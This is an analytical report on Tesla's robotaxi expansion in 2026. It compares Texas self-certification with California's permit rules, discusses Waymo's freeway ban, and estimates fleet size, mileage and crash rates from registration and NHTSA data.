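Tesla holds the lowest permit from each agency: the DMV's permit for testing with a driver and the commission's charter-party permit. When the unmonitored Austin rides began, Tesla had not yet applied to test without a driver. A month later, DMV records showed that Tesla had reported zero autonomous test miles in California for the sixth year in a row (Goytia, 2026, *Tesla Posts Sixth Year of Zero CA Test Miles*). MarkLines' *Tesla not taking steps toward driverless vehicle permits in California* reported, citing the records and a state spokesperson, that Tesla had done nothing in 2025 to win approval. These accounts date from early 2026, so they don't rule out an application later in the year.

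Under California law, Tesla's Bay Area service is therefore a car service with human drivers. The employee behind the wheel is the driver even when FSD (Supervised) is on. California does not treat the cars as autonomous vehicles, and Tesla does not report their miles as autonomous testing. Bloomberg made the same distinction when it called Austin the only city with Tesla robotaxi rides.

The same model of car, with similar software, has a different legal status in each state. Tesla has told Texas that its Austin cars can drive themselves, but it has not made that claim to the California DMV about the cars that carry passengers there. Tesla can defend this difference because SAE automation levels apply to the feature in use, not the car.

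Money may be one reason Tesla has not made that claim. If it reclassified the Bay Area rides as autonomous testing, the commission's decisions would bar it from charging for them, and it would also have to report the software's failures. Tesla has not given a reason.

### California's new rules of 2026

On April 28, 2026, the California DMV adopted new regulations for autonomous vehicles. The California State Assembly (2026), in a paper for a June hearing, called them the most significant update since the DMV first allowed driverless testing and deployment in April 2018. The DMV had taken three rounds of public comments between April 2025 and February 2026, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*.

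A company must now complete 50,000 miles of testing with a driver and another 50,000 without one before deploying ordinary cars. It must also submit a safety case, a structured argument that its hardware, software and operations are safe. For heavy trucks, the requirement is 500,000 miles in each stage of testing, according to *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* (Fredly, 2026).

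Tesla's roughly 130 Bay Area cars would cover 50,000 miles in about four days if each drove 100 miles a day. But those miles would have to be driven in autonomous testing under the DMV's permit, and Tesla has reported none.

Meeting the threshold is also weak evidence of safety. Driving 50,000 miles without a crash would show, with 95 percent confidence, only that the cars crash less than once every 17,000 miles. Tesla's Austin cars did better than that with monitors aboard. The safety case matters more because the company has to explain in it why its cars should be safe in situations the test miles did not include.

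Other new rules apply after a company has its permit. Since July 1, police officers who see a violation can issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance," and the company has 72 hours to respond, according to Inside Global Tech. Companies must also answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. Emergency officials can close off an area electronically, and the company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid it. The rules also set standards for remote staff, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*.

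On traffic tickets, California was catching up with Texas, where the 2017 act had already made the system's owner answerable for violations.

The rules may change, because the Teamsters, a union that represents truck drivers, sued in August to have them repealed. Days later, the DMV issued its first permits for testing autonomous trucks, according to *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* (Popa, 2026).

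### Ten driverless cars in each state

Suppose a small company owns ten Level 4 cars and wants to sell rides in them with no employee aboard.

In Texas, a company with ten robotaxis must title, register and insure the cars, get a ride-hailing permit and pay the annual fee. It must also send its emergency plan to the Department of Public Safety, then fill in the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles (TxDMV) online form with the details of the cars and sign the statement. Once TxDMV confirms that the form is complete, the company can carry paying passengers, even if the cars have never driven in Texas. If it buys another car, it has 30 days to tell the state. On January 22, 2026, the company would not have needed to submit the emergency plan or the form.

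In California, the company starts with a drivered testing permit and puts a trained driver in each car. If each of the ten cars drives 150 miles a day, they reach 50,000 miles in about 33 days. The company then applies for the driverless testing permit, takes the drivers out and tests for about another 33 days. Next, it writes its safety case and applies to the DMV for a deployment permit. After it gets that permit, it applies to the Public Utilities Commission, which also requires a passenger safety plan.

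The driving takes a little over two months. If the gap between the DMV's approval and the commission's were as long as it was for Waymo in 2026, the total would be about 11 months, plus the time the DMV takes to review three applications.

Operating in California also costs more afterward. To answer emergency calls within 30 seconds at any hour, the company needs someone on duty all 168 hours of the week. That takes at least four full-time employees for ten cars, whereas Waymo can spread the cost over thousands.

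In both states the company must also report crashes to NHTSA.

### Self-certification or prior evidence

The argument for the Texas approach has changed little since 2017. According to the House Research Organization's *Specifying requirements for the operation of autonomous vehicles* (2017), supporters of that year's bill argued that clear, light rules would give developers certainty, and that companies already had a strong incentive to exceed safety standards because they needed consumers' trust. General Motors and Waymo testified for the bill, and no witness opposed it. Some critics thought it regulated too much and wanted to leave the technology to the market.

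The supporters also argued that autonomous cars had already proven safer than human drivers. That claim was premature in 2017, when no company was running a regular driverless service. Their argument about trust is better, at least for large companies. Musk's remark that a single accident would make headlines worldwide suggests that Tesla felt the pressure. A small company with no reputation to protect has less to lose. Critics in 2017 feared that such companies would fit cars with autonomous technology and then be unable to pay for the damage, so they asked for higher insurance limits, which the legislature did not add.

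A fast legal route also lets companies learn sooner from real passengers. Waymo used this route more than Tesla did, and by late May 2026 it had registered more than 13 times as many cars in Texas, Bloomberg Law reported. The need for a state permit wasn't what held Tesla back in Austin, since Texas law would have let it run hundreds of unmonitored cars in January, when it ran one at a time.

The main objection to self-certification is that the company making the statement also profits from it. TxDMV has no test results to check the statement against. When a member of the public told the department that the cars should have to pass a driving test, as people do, it replied that it had no power to require one. Legislators were more divided by 2025. The Texas House had passed the 2017 act by 137 votes to 1, but it passed Senate Bill 2807 by 96 to 42. The vote does not show whether the 42 wanted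 stricter rules or none.

Texas also collects very little data that outsiders can use, and does not even require companies to report mileage. Austin's officials still preferred the new law to the old one. One of them told the Austin Monitor that the permits, the emergency plans and the power to suspend were "all things we really advocated for."

California's system produces more data than Texas's, but only about companies that enter it. Tesla runs its Bay Area cars as driver assistance, so the state's autonomous-vehicle records don't cover that fleet, which is roughly three times the size of the one in Austin. Although California's rules are stricter, the state has so far gathered less evidence about Tesla's automated driving than the federal crash reports from Texas have provided.

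### The freeway ban on Waymo

Requiring approval in advance does not prevent every safety problem either. In November 2026 the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, although the company had passed every stage of the permit system. *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026) describes two incidents behind the order. On November 5, three Waymo cars drove into a construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco.

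The DMV called Waymo's freeway driving an imminent hazard to public safety and banned it, for both testing and passenger rides, in an order that took effect on November 11. The ban will last until Waymo gives the department enough evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations.

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025 and stopped them the following May, after its cars had driven into freeway work zones. It recalled the software in 3,871 vehicles to try to fix the problem and resumed the rides in late July. The DMV had imposed an earlier restriction after incidents on May 18. Six months later, Waymo's cars were still entering work zones.

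Waymo said there was no collision on US 101 and nobody was hurt. Digital Journal reported in *Waymo pulls self-driving cars from US freeways after California ban* (2026) that the company paused freeway rides in its other markets too. Waymo kept its cars running on ordinary streets.

Years of testing and several permits did not prevent these incidents, as supporters of self-certification can fairly point out. Work zones change from night to night, and no fixed number of test miles could cover them all. But the DMV could act within five days of the second incident because it already had the power to restrict Waymo's permit, and that power did more to protect road workers in November than the testing requirements had.

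Texas would have moved more slowly. TxDMV would first have had to show that serious injury was likely, which seems plausible with workers on the road, and then give Waymo time to fix the problem. If it had allowed two weeks, and the decision had taken another 11 to 20 days to become final, the cars could have stayed on the freeway for about a month. If Waymo had certified a fix within the two weeks, as it might well have done after the May incidents, TxDMV could not have imposed the restriction without starting again.

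California was slower to tell the public. The order had been in force for six days before the San Francisco Business Times reported it.

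## April to December 2026: growth beyond the first few cars

In mid-March 2026 Tesla was running one car at a time without a safety monitor in Austin. By early December it offered rides without a monitor in eight cities in Texas and Florida and had 1,958 automated cars on the Texas register, up from 42 in late May. Growth was slow until August and fast afterward. The number of cars carrying riders also rose, but it was harder to measure and probably much smaller.

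| City | First rides without a monitor, 2026 | Service area in late 2026, square miles |
|---|---|---|
| Austin | January 22 | 690 |
| Dallas | April 18 | 150 |
| Houston | April 18 | 254 |
| Miami | July 3 | 59 |
| Orlando | July 21 | 26 |
| Tampa | July 21 | 24 |
| Fort Worth | November 2 | 144 |
| San Antonio | November 9 | 274 |

The first Houston zone covered about 24 square miles of suburbs, nearly 14 miles northwest of downtown, and Robotaxi Tracker found only two cars there, according to Axios' *Tesla launches Robotaxi service in Houston, but there's a catch* (2026). The Dallas zone was about the same size but included all of downtown. In Austin, about a dozen of the 40-odd robotaxis were running without a monitor by then, a much larger share than in March.

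Joann Muller, Axios' transportation correspondent, called the rollout "pretty conservative." She noted that Tesla was about to report its quarterly results and would want to show investors some progress. The first unmonitored rides, in January, began six days before an earnings call, and Orlando and Tampa opened the day before the July call. Fort Worth and San Antonio don't fit this pattern, since they opened in autumn, well after the October call.

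On June 3 Tesla opened the whole Austin metropolitan area to unmonitored cars, including the airport, Tesla's factory and suburbs such as Pflugerville and Manor. Robotaxi Tracker counted about 20 such cars in Austin at the time, and some others kept their monitors until about early August. Basenor's *Tesla Austin Robotaxi Fleet Goes Fully Unsupervised at One Year* mistakenly took the wider area to mean that the entire fleet had lost its monitors.

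### Waits and failed trips in spring

*Tesla's robotaxi rollout features Texas-sized wait times* (Reuters, 2026) describes a reporter's 5-mile trip in Dallas, from Southern Methodist University to City Hall, that took nearly two hours on a Monday afternoon. The reporter tried for 36 minutes to find an available car, then waited 19 minutes for it to arrive. The car avoided the expressway and drove for almost 35 minutes on ordinary streets, then stopped at a parking lot a 15-minute walk from City Hall. Uber had offered a car in 8 minutes and a 22-minute ride.

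A support agent said the area around City Hall was "restricted," although it was on Tesla's published map. "We're still in the beta version," the agent said. On another Dallas ride, the car failed four times to make a left turn opposite a freeway exit with "do not enter" signs, circling the block between attempts. It made the turn soon after the rider described the problem to a remote attendant, though it isn't clear whether the attendant intervened.

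In Houston, a second reporter got one ride. When she requested another, the app offered the same car, then canceled, and she couldn't get a ride in the next half hour. This was predictable because the zone had only two cars, which could serve just four bookings an hour if each trip took 30 minutes, including the drive to the pickup.

The Austin results are the most useful because a reporter checked the waiting time there eight times a day for three weeks in April. No car was available in 27 percent of the checks, and the wait exceeded 15 minutes in about half. When Austin American-Statesman reporters ordered two robotaxis, they waited 29 and 13 minutes, according to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram. The newspaper put the average wait for a Waymo in Austin, which riders book through Uber, at three to six minutes in normal periods and 10 to 15 at peak times.

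Fleet size explains much of the difference. Citing a slideshow by Austin officials, Reuters reported on May 12 that Tesla had about 50 cars in the city and Waymo had more than 250. The slideshow may be the one the City of Austin (2026) lists for an April 29 briefing on automated vehicles.

The gap was bigger across Texas, where Waymo had 577 registered vehicles in late May and Tesla had 42. Avride, a lesser-known company, had 317, Parameter reported.

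Some of the failures had nothing to do with the number of cars, though. On a trip to a Dallas farmers' market, for example, a robotaxi left its passenger on the wrong side of a freeway.

### 170 rides in August

In mid-August, Robotaxi Tracker had recorded 170 rides in Austin over two weeks, in 54 cars, none with a monitor. McKanna, who runs the site, told The Verge that Tesla seemed to have stopped supervised rides there "for a couple weeks now." Cars he had previously listed as supervised were now carrying passengers without a monitor, according to The Next Web's *Tesla’s Austin robotaxis are now fully driverless, tracking shows*. Bonk (2026) interpreted the same data more cautiously in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*.

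If the 170 rides were typical and independent, the absence of a monitor in all of them would mean, with 95 percent confidence, that fewer than 1.8 percent of all rides had one (3/170, by the rule of three). But a monitor probably stayed with a car for many rides, so the rides were not independent. Counting the 54 cars instead raises the upper limit to 3/54, or about 5.6 percent.

The data also hint at how many cars were working. If N cars are equally likely to turn up, the expected number of different cars in 170 rides is

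N × [1 − (1 − 1/N)^170].

This equals 54 when N is about 57. So if Tesla used its Austin cars evenly, the tracker had seen almost all of them, and few monitored cars could have gone unseen. If some cars worked much less than others, the total was higher.

The tracker's weakness is that most of its data came from people whose phones automatically logged their trips, and who are likely to be enthusiasts. If Tesla had kept monitors in cars serving particular neighborhoods or hours that these riders seldom used, the tracker could have missed those cars. But riders on Reddit and X also said that the monitors had gone, and nobody seems to have reported a ride with a monitor during those two weeks.

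McKanna had spent the summer as an intern on Tesla's robotaxi team. The Next Web rightly put this near the top of its article, because Tesla had been paying the person whose site most reporters used to check the company's statements. The internship made the tracker less independent in August than in January, when McKanna's figures contradicted Musk's, though it doesn't make the count wrong.

It is less certain how much of the growth came from newly added cars, because part of the increase was a correction to the count. A week earlier, the site had listed only 28 active unmonitored cars across all six cities where Tesla then offered such rides. McKanna then revised his sources and found nearly twice as many in Austin alone, plus about 30 in Dallas and Houston. An older estimate still circulating that week showed the Austin fleet shrinking from about 25 cars in spring to 17.

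Tesla's mileage supports the higher count. The company reported about 620,000 unmonitored miles between July 22 and September 3, or about 14,400 a day. The 84 cars McKanna had found in Texas would each have to drive about 170 miles a day to cover that distance, which is a reasonable workload for a taxi. If there were only 28 cars, each would have to drive over 500 miles a day.

Tesla had therefore probably taken the monitors out of its public rides in Austin by mid-August, almost seven months after Musk announced the first rides without them. The records show that nobody sat in the front, but they don't show whether anyone was watching remotely.

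### The Cybercab

Tesla's two-seat Cybercab began carrying paying passengers in Austin on September 3, after Tesla employees tried it in August. It has no steering wheel or pedals, so a monitor could not drive it. Tesla could put a monitor back in a Model Y if the software got worse, but an employee in a Cybercab could at most order it to stop.

*A Storm of Cybercabs* (Condon, 2026), an Associated Press report, contrasted the launch with a finding that 70 percent of Americans are uncomfortable with driverless cars. The first riders were unusually favorable to Tesla, even compared with the other 30 percent. *Tesla's active robotaxi fleet in Austin crashes back to 8 vehicles* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla had invited supporters and influencers to Austin, and that their videos filled X for several days.

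Reviews of the new car were mixed. The Verge found the ride smooth but complained of a long wait, hesitant driving and an awkward drop-off. CNBC reported similar complaints from passengers, as well as trouble with the doors. One early rider spent 70 minutes on a trip that should have taken 10. Reuters had experienced long waits and poor drop-offs with the Model Ys in spring, so those problems came more from the service than from the new car.

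Tesla opened Cybercab rides to the public in Dallas on November 19, as Elluswamy had told investors in October to expect the following month. Miami is due to follow on December 10, according to Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*.

### NHTSA's audit of the certification

On the day of the Austin launch, NHTSA opened an audit (AQ26002) of how Tesla had certified the Cybercab. Tesla had told the agency that the Cybercab met every applicable federal safety standard. The dispute is over which standards apply. Regulators wrote many of them for cars with a driver, and those standards refer to equipment the Cybercab lacks, such as mirrors and a brake pedal.

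A company with such a car has two main options. It can ask NHTSA for an exemption, which under federal law generally covers no more than 2,500 vehicles a year. Or it can conclude that a rule about a part such as a brake pedal doesn't apply to a car without one, and certify the car without an exemption. The second option doesn't limit the number of vehicles, which matters to a company that wants to build hundreds of thousands.

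In its audit, NHTSA wants to examine the process and technical data behind Tesla's certification, particularly how much it depended on deciding that some standards did not apply. The audit does not cover how well the software drives. The agency says the Cybercab lacks "permanently attached" controls, which leaves open whether staff can plug in temporary ones to move a stranded car.

NHTSA set no deadline when it opened the audit, and it has not stopped Tesla from adding cars or cities. The agency estimated that the audit covered 1,000 Cybercabs, but Tesla had registered more than that in Texas alone by the end of November. If NHTSA rejects Tesla's reading of the standards, the company might have to modify the cars or apply for an exemption, and each new Cybercab makes that outcome more expensive.

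### Registered cars and working cars

Tesla's total on the TxDMV register rose quickly, mostly in large batches.

| Date in 2026 | Tesla cars registered in Texas | Cybercabs among them | Waymo cars registered in Texas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | 42 | No figure | 577 |
| September 3 | About 420 | 45 | No figure |
| September 22 | 476 | 67 | No figure |
| October 21 | 811 | 449 | No figure |
| November 10 | 1,302 | 573 | 1,297 |
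| November 17 | 1,507 | 773 | 1,321 |
| December 4 | 1,958 | 1,224 | No figure |

Tesla first passed Waymo on November 10. Waymo retook the lead, then lost it a week later when Tesla registered 200 Cybercabs and one Model Y in one afternoon, according to *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (2026) from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Tesla added 285 more on November 26.

A company doesn't have to use a car it has registered, and the register doesn't show where the car is. IT之家 described a video of more than 50 Cybercabs in a Dallas parking lot in mid-November, days before public Cybercab rides began in the city. Those cars may well have been on the register already. Registering is free, so Tesla has no reason to wait until it has chargers, cleaners and customers for each car.

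Outside counts confirm that many registered cars were not in regular use. In September, Lambert reported that observers had matched only 265 of the 476 registered cars to license plates seen on the road, and had seen 179 of them in the previous 30 days. *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas* (Hale, 2026) reports that riders had logged 518 of the 1,107 Cybercabs registered at the end of November. None of these figures shows how many cars were working on a given day, and Hale's 518 would include a car seen once in September and parked ever since.

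The lowest count understates the size of the Austin fleet. Lambert reported on September 22 that riders had seen only eight Tesla robotaxis carrying passengers in Austin in the previous week, after more than 100 in early September, and concluded that the fleet had not grown in 15 months. But Tesla reported an average of roughly 50,000 miles a day without a safety monitor in the car between early September and mid-October, most of them probably in Austin. Eight cars driving nonstop at 30 mph would cover only 5,760 miles a day.

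The more likely explanation for most of the fall is that the observers left. Lambert noted that the influencers had left the city and that ride videos had all but stopped. Some of the difference could also come from empty driving, since the tracker counted cars with riders in them, while Tesla counted all miles driven without a monitor, with or without riders.

Waymo's mileage can be used to estimate roughly how many Tesla robotaxis were working in October. Waymo's 250 or so Austin cars averaged about 406,000 miles a week in spring, or 232 miles per car per day. At that rate, Tesla would have needed about 270 cars to drive the 438,000 miles it reported in Austin in one October week, and about 340 to cover all its cities. It would have needed more if its cars each drove less than Waymo's. Texas had 811 Teslas on its register at about that time.

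Kothari reported that by December, Robotaxi Tracker put Tesla's whole fleet at more than 1,300 cars. The count draws on public records as well as sightings, so it may include cars that had not yet entered service.

### Miles without a monitor

Tesla has published running totals of the miles its robotaxis have driven without a monitor:

| Date of figure, 2026 | Total miles without a monitor | Average miles per day since the previous figure |
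|---|---|---|
| July 22 | Over 380,000 | 2,100, counted from January 22 |
| September 3 | Over 1 million | 14,400 |
| October | Over 3.3 million | About 50,000 |

Tesla's July figure was 380,000 unsupervised miles across six cities (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). Its robotaxis had driven 2.4 million paid miles in all by then, so at most 16 percent of those were without an employee in the car. Tesla announced its first million unsupervised miles at the Cybercab event. *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026) and *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles* (Dow, 2026) both noted how sharply the total had risen in six weeks.

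In October, Tesla began publishing a safety report with mileage for each city. From January 22 to October 18, its cars in Dallas drove 608,130 miles without a monitor, more than its cars in any other city except Austin.

On December 2 Tesla announced 10 million "autonomous" miles but, as Kothari pointed out, did not say whether they included rides with an employee in the car. If Tesla had kept up the mileage of its best October week, it would have driven a little under 7 million unmonitored miles by then. To reach 10 million without supervised rides, it would have had to average twice that week's mileage, which is possible given how many cars it added in November. But adding the roughly 2 million paid miles Tesla had driven with an employee by July to the 7 million also gives a total near 9 million, and any Bay Area rides since then would raise it further. Because the announced figure may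 include supervised miles, it should not be used as the next entry in the table.

### Waymo's scale

In late October Musk wrote that the race with Waymo in Austin "was never a real contest." He was replying to a chart based on Robotaxi Tracker's data, which showed 438,000 miles for Tesla in the week to October 18 and 406,000 for Waymo. Lambert (2026), in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*, noted that Tesla's figure was its best week so far, 30 percent above the week before, while Waymo's was an average for April to June, because Waymo publishes its mileage about three months after each quarter ends.

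Waymo had probably grown in the meantime. Its registered cars in Texas more than doubled between late May and mid-November, although the same caution about registered cars applies to Waymo. Even so, Tesla had been running about 50 cars in Austin in spring, most of them with monitors. Coming anywhere near Waymo's mileage there six months later was an achievement, and more than most outside observers would have predicted in May.

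Nationally the two companies were far apart:

| | Tesla | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Miles per week without a driver or monitor | 558,000, best week to October 18 | 3.9 million, average for April to June |
| Total such miles | Over 3.3 million by October | 271.3 million since 2020 |
| US cities with such rides | 8 in November | 15 in October |
| Paid rides per week | Not disclosed | Over 500,000 in October |

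Waymo drove seven times as far each week as Tesla did in its best week. Lambert noted that Waymo's operations in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the Bay Area were each larger than Tesla's entire network. Waymo has also had delays. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the company served six metropolitan areas, provided more than 400,000 rides a week, and planned to launch in 20 new cities during the year. By October it appeared to have launched in about half that number.

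Tesla's supporters can point to its growth rate instead. According to Kothari, Waymo took about ten years to drive its first 10 million autonomous miles on public roads and about one more year to drive the next 10 million. Tesla announced its first 10 million less than 18 months after its first robotaxi ride. The comparison favors Tesla, because Waymo's total includes its early research driving, while Tesla had spent years developing its software in customers' cars before the robotaxi count began. Still, Tesla went from 2,100 miles a day to 50,000 within months and could close a sevenfold gap quickly if it kept growing that fast, though it is uncertain whether it can. TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait* expressed doubt that Tesla would catch up.

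### Musk's forecasts for 2026

In January Musk predicted that robotaxis would be widespread in the United States by the end of 2026. On January 28 he told investors more specifically that he expected fully autonomous cars in a quarter to half of the country by then, if regulators agreed. With less than four weeks left in the year, Tesla is far short of this. The metropolitan areas around its eight cities have about 34 million residents, or 10 percent of the US population, but the mapped zones cover only about 1,600 square miles in all. At an assumed 3,000 residents per square mile, those zones have about 5 million residents, or 1.4 percent of the population.

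Tesla planned to open seven new areas in the first half of the year. By the end of June it had opened two, Dallas and Houston. Miami followed three days after the deadline, and San Antonio became the seventh on November 9. Fortune reported the deadline as the end of the year. Tesla would have met that deadline, but only if Dallas and Fort Worth are counted separately. Phoenix and Las Vegas, which Musk had named in 2025 as future locations, still had no service. Nevada had approved only 10 of the 5,000 cars Tesla requested, according to The Next Web, so regulation explains part of the delay in Las Vegas.

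In January, Musk forecast that the fleet would roughly double every month. The number of Teslas on the Texas register rose from 42 to 1,958 in 190 days, doubling about every 34 days. Musk was wrong about when the growth would begin but nearly right about its speed, at least for cars registered in Texas.

In April, as Tesla was preparing to expand to five more cities, Musk said the robotaxis were unlikely to bring in meaningful revenue in 2026, Insurance Journal reported. His forecast has held up. If riders paid $2.60 a mile, roughly the rate on one Austin trip early in the year, thirteen weeks at the 558,000 miles of Tesla's best October week would bring in about $19 million. In October, Tesla reported total revenue of $28.05 billion for the third quarter.

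The schedule for customers' own cars has slipped again. In July 2025 Musk forecast that they would drive unsupervised by the end of that year. In October 2026 Tesla told investors that owners would be able to add their cars to the robotaxi fleet in 2027, seven years after the date Musk gave at Autonomy Day. Tesla may depend less on customers' cars by then. IT之家 reported that the company plans to end Cybertruck production in Texas by late summer 2027 to make room for the Cybercab, and to expand its Berlin factory to build up to a million Cybercabs a year from 2029.

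## April to December 2026: crashes and complaints after the monitors left

Tesla's robotaxis had 24 reported crashes without a safety monitor from May to September 2026, in nearly 2 million miles. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026) compiled the figures from NHTSA's latest data. That is one crash per 83,000 miles, compared with one per 43,000 for the monitored cars in Austin up to January. But the roads, the software and the cars had also changed, so the improvement doesn't show that removing the monitors was safe.

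The 24 crashes do not include 19 others that happened with a monitor aboard, 17 of them by March and one in April. They also appear to exclude crashes during Tesla's tests, which involved more injuries than crashes in the passenger service.

### The crashes from May to September

Tesla reported three crashes without a safety monitor in the car in each month from May to July, nine in August and six in September. The table lists all six from May and June, and the September crash in which a passenger reported an injury.

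| Month | City | Speed, mph | What happened | Passengers | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | Houston | 2 | Remote driver hits a tree stump | No figure | Tesla's remote driver |
| May | Dallas | 5 | Robotaxi hits a chain across a parking lot entrance | None | Software |
| May | Austin | No figure | Construction truck stops, then reverses into the robotaxi | None | Other driver |
| June | Austin | No figure | SUV reverses into the robotaxi in a parking lot | One | Other driver |
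| June | Austin | 0 | SUV changing lanes hits another car, then the robotaxi | None | Other driver |
| June | Dallas | 0 | Another vehicle hits the parked robotaxi | None | Other driver |
| September | Dallas | 29 | Robotaxi drives over a pothole near a work zone | Two | Road and possibly software |

Other drivers caused four of the first six crashes. The clearest case was in Austin in June. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* describes a robotaxi waiting at a red arrow in a left-turn lane when an SUV behind it moved right, struck a car in the next lane and then hit the robotaxi's right side. EVWire reported that the robotaxi in that month's Dallas crash was also stationary.

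The parking lot crash in June is less clear. In Tesla's narrative, the robotaxi stopped behind an SUV, which then reversed into it, but Tesla recorded the robotaxi's movement as "Backing." Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* noted the contradiction and suggested that the car may have been trying to get out of the way. If so, the software did what a good driver would do. Of the four crashes Electrek examined, this was the only one in which the robotaxi needed a tow.

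Three of the seven crashes in the table happened in Austin, three in Dallas and one in Houston. Electrek cited Robotaxi Tracker's June count of about 16 active cars in Austin, compared with seven in Dallas and three in Houston, the two newer cities. By that count, Dallas and Houston had more crashes per car in May and June than Austin did, but with one fewer crash, Dallas would have had a lower rate than Austin.

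In August, shortly before the Cybercab launch, TechRadar's *Tesla’s Robotaxi gets caught crashing through bollards* covered another collision with a fixed object. The collision is probably one of the nine that Tesla reported for that month.

### A tree stump in Houston

The Houston crash happened in May, about a month after Tesla opened its service there. A Model Y had stopped on a dead-end residential road and needed help getting out. A remote operator began to guide it, and the car went onto a grassy slope. As the operator kept trying to recover it, the car, moving at 2 mph, hit what Tesla called "a hidden tree stump." Nobody was hurt, and the car didn't need a tow.

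Tesla entered the operator type as "Remote (Commercial / Test)," a category it had not used in any earlier robotaxi crash report. It had not marked a remote operator in its reports on the two previous crashes that happened during remote driving. The new entry is more accurate and lets anyone searching the data find such crashes without reading every narrative.

A safety monitor would have helped here even without quick reactions, because the monitor could have gotten out, looked at the slope and driven the car back to the road by hand. A remote operator sees only what the cameras show, and they can miss a stump hidden in grass.

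One rescue can't show how often the cars need rescuing, though Electrek treated the crash as a sign of this. Electrek partly acknowledged the problem when it noted that Tesla does not disclose how often remote operators step in. It also wrote that every remote intervention in a crash report had ended in a collision, which is true by definition because Tesla doesn't file a crash report when an operator gets a car out safely.

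### Five crashes under remote driving

In November Motorhead counted five crashes in which a remote operator was driving, three of them after January 22. Tesla's narratives confirm three of the five, the collisions with the metal fence in July 2025, the construction barricade in January 2026 and the Houston stump. The other two must be more recent, because they are not among the 22 reports Tesla had filed by mid-June, and EVWire attributed both crashes in the next month's filing to other drivers.

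Motorhead also found that Tesla had failed to mark a remote operator in two of the five reports, which matches the fence and barricade crashes. The count of five therefore looks right, although Motorhead is the only source for the last two.

In four of the five cases, the robotaxi had stopped or could not proceed before the operator took over. The fifth narrative gives no reason for the takeover. Motorhead argued that the crashes raise doubts about Tesla's claim to Level 4 automation but accepted that they do not disqualify the cars. This is correct, because a car waiting on a dead-end road has reached a safe stop by itself, even if it can't finish the trip.

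The crashes are more troubling as evidence about remote driving. If all three remote-driving crashes since January were in cars without a monitor, they make up one in eight of the unmonitored crashes. Remote operators can drive at no more than 10 mph, and Tesla says they drive only as a last resort, so they must account for very little of the distance. If they drove as much as 1 percent of the 2 million miles, they would have crashed about once every 6,700 miles, while the software crashed about once every 94,000. However, operators take over in awkward places, where driving is harder than usual.

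Motorhead also searched more than 2,700 crash reports that Waymo and Zoox had filed since 2021 and found none in which someone was driving the car remotely. This is expected, because staff at both companies advise the cars rather than drive them.

Tesla still reported its automated system as "verified engaged" in all five cases. Motorhead found this odd, but NHTSA's order covers any crash in which the system was on within the previous 30 seconds, so the entry may be correct if the operator had just taken over.

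### A chain and a pothole in Dallas

Tesla's first reported crash in Dallas, in May, resembled an earlier one in Austin. The Dallas robotaxi, a Model Y, turned right into a parking lot entrance at 5 mph and hit a thin metal chain blocking the entrance. In September 2025, another Model Y had turned left into a parking lot in Austin and hit a chain at 6 mph.

The Austin car had a monitor and the Dallas car did not, so having a monitor doesn't always prevent this kind of mistake. A chain is thin, and a person in the passenger seat may not see it much sooner than the cameras detect it. The repetition matters more than the damage, because it means that either Tesla had not fixed the problem in eight months or its fix did not work in Dallas. Hitting a chain at 5 mph scratches a bumper, but the same mistake could be dangerous with a cable or a gate at a higher speed.

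In September, a Model Y carrying two riders drove over a pothole at about 29 mph while going straight on a street near a work zone. According to Tesla's summary, reproduced in The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*, one customer "alleged they sought medical care." The federal record lists a minor injury with hospitalization.

Motorhead wrote that this crash "required hospitalization," which is stronger than Tesla's summary. The summary gives only the customer's account of seeking care, which can mean a visit to a clinic. The car was near a work zone, where a careful driver slows down and expects a rough surface, though drivers often hit potholes without seeing them. Whether 29 mph was too fast depends on the posted limit and on how visible the hole was.

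### Eight Cybercab crashes

In mid-November, several outlets reported that the Cybercab had crashed eight times in the two months after its launch. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) credited the count to Electrek. AutoPro's *Taxi tự lái Cybercab của Tesla đâm va 8 lần* (2026) dated the underlying NHTSA release to November 16.

The eight crashes include some from taxi service and some from testing. Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* reported that four happened in driverless taxi service, at no more than about 5 mph. The two crashes with reported injuries happened during tests at higher speeds with a test driver aboard. The test cars presumably had temporary controls.

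The four crashes in service are therefore comparable to the low-speed Model Y crashes. Some of them are probably already in Motorhead's 24, so adding eight to that total would count them twice. The two injury crashes do not seem to be in the total, because Motorhead lists only three injury crashes since July 2025: two involving monitors in Austin that July, and the Dallas pothole crash.

The test crashes matter even though no customers were involved, because they happened on a new model, at speeds where a collision can hurt someone, and with a person there to intervene. But companies test cars partly to find faults, and test drivers may take the Cybercab into situations that Tesla would not yet allow in service. Tesla has not published Cybercab mileage separately, so nobody outside the company can calculate a crash rate from the eight crashes.

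Another Cybercab crashed in Philadelphia, where Tesla has no permit to run robotaxis, so it was not carrying paying passengers. In *Tesla Cybercab loses its entire door panel in a Philadelphia crash*, Lambert (2026) reported in early October that the car had lost its entire driver-side door panel and that it was unclear who was at fault. The crash could be one of the eight.

### "Zero notable incidents" in 380,000 miles

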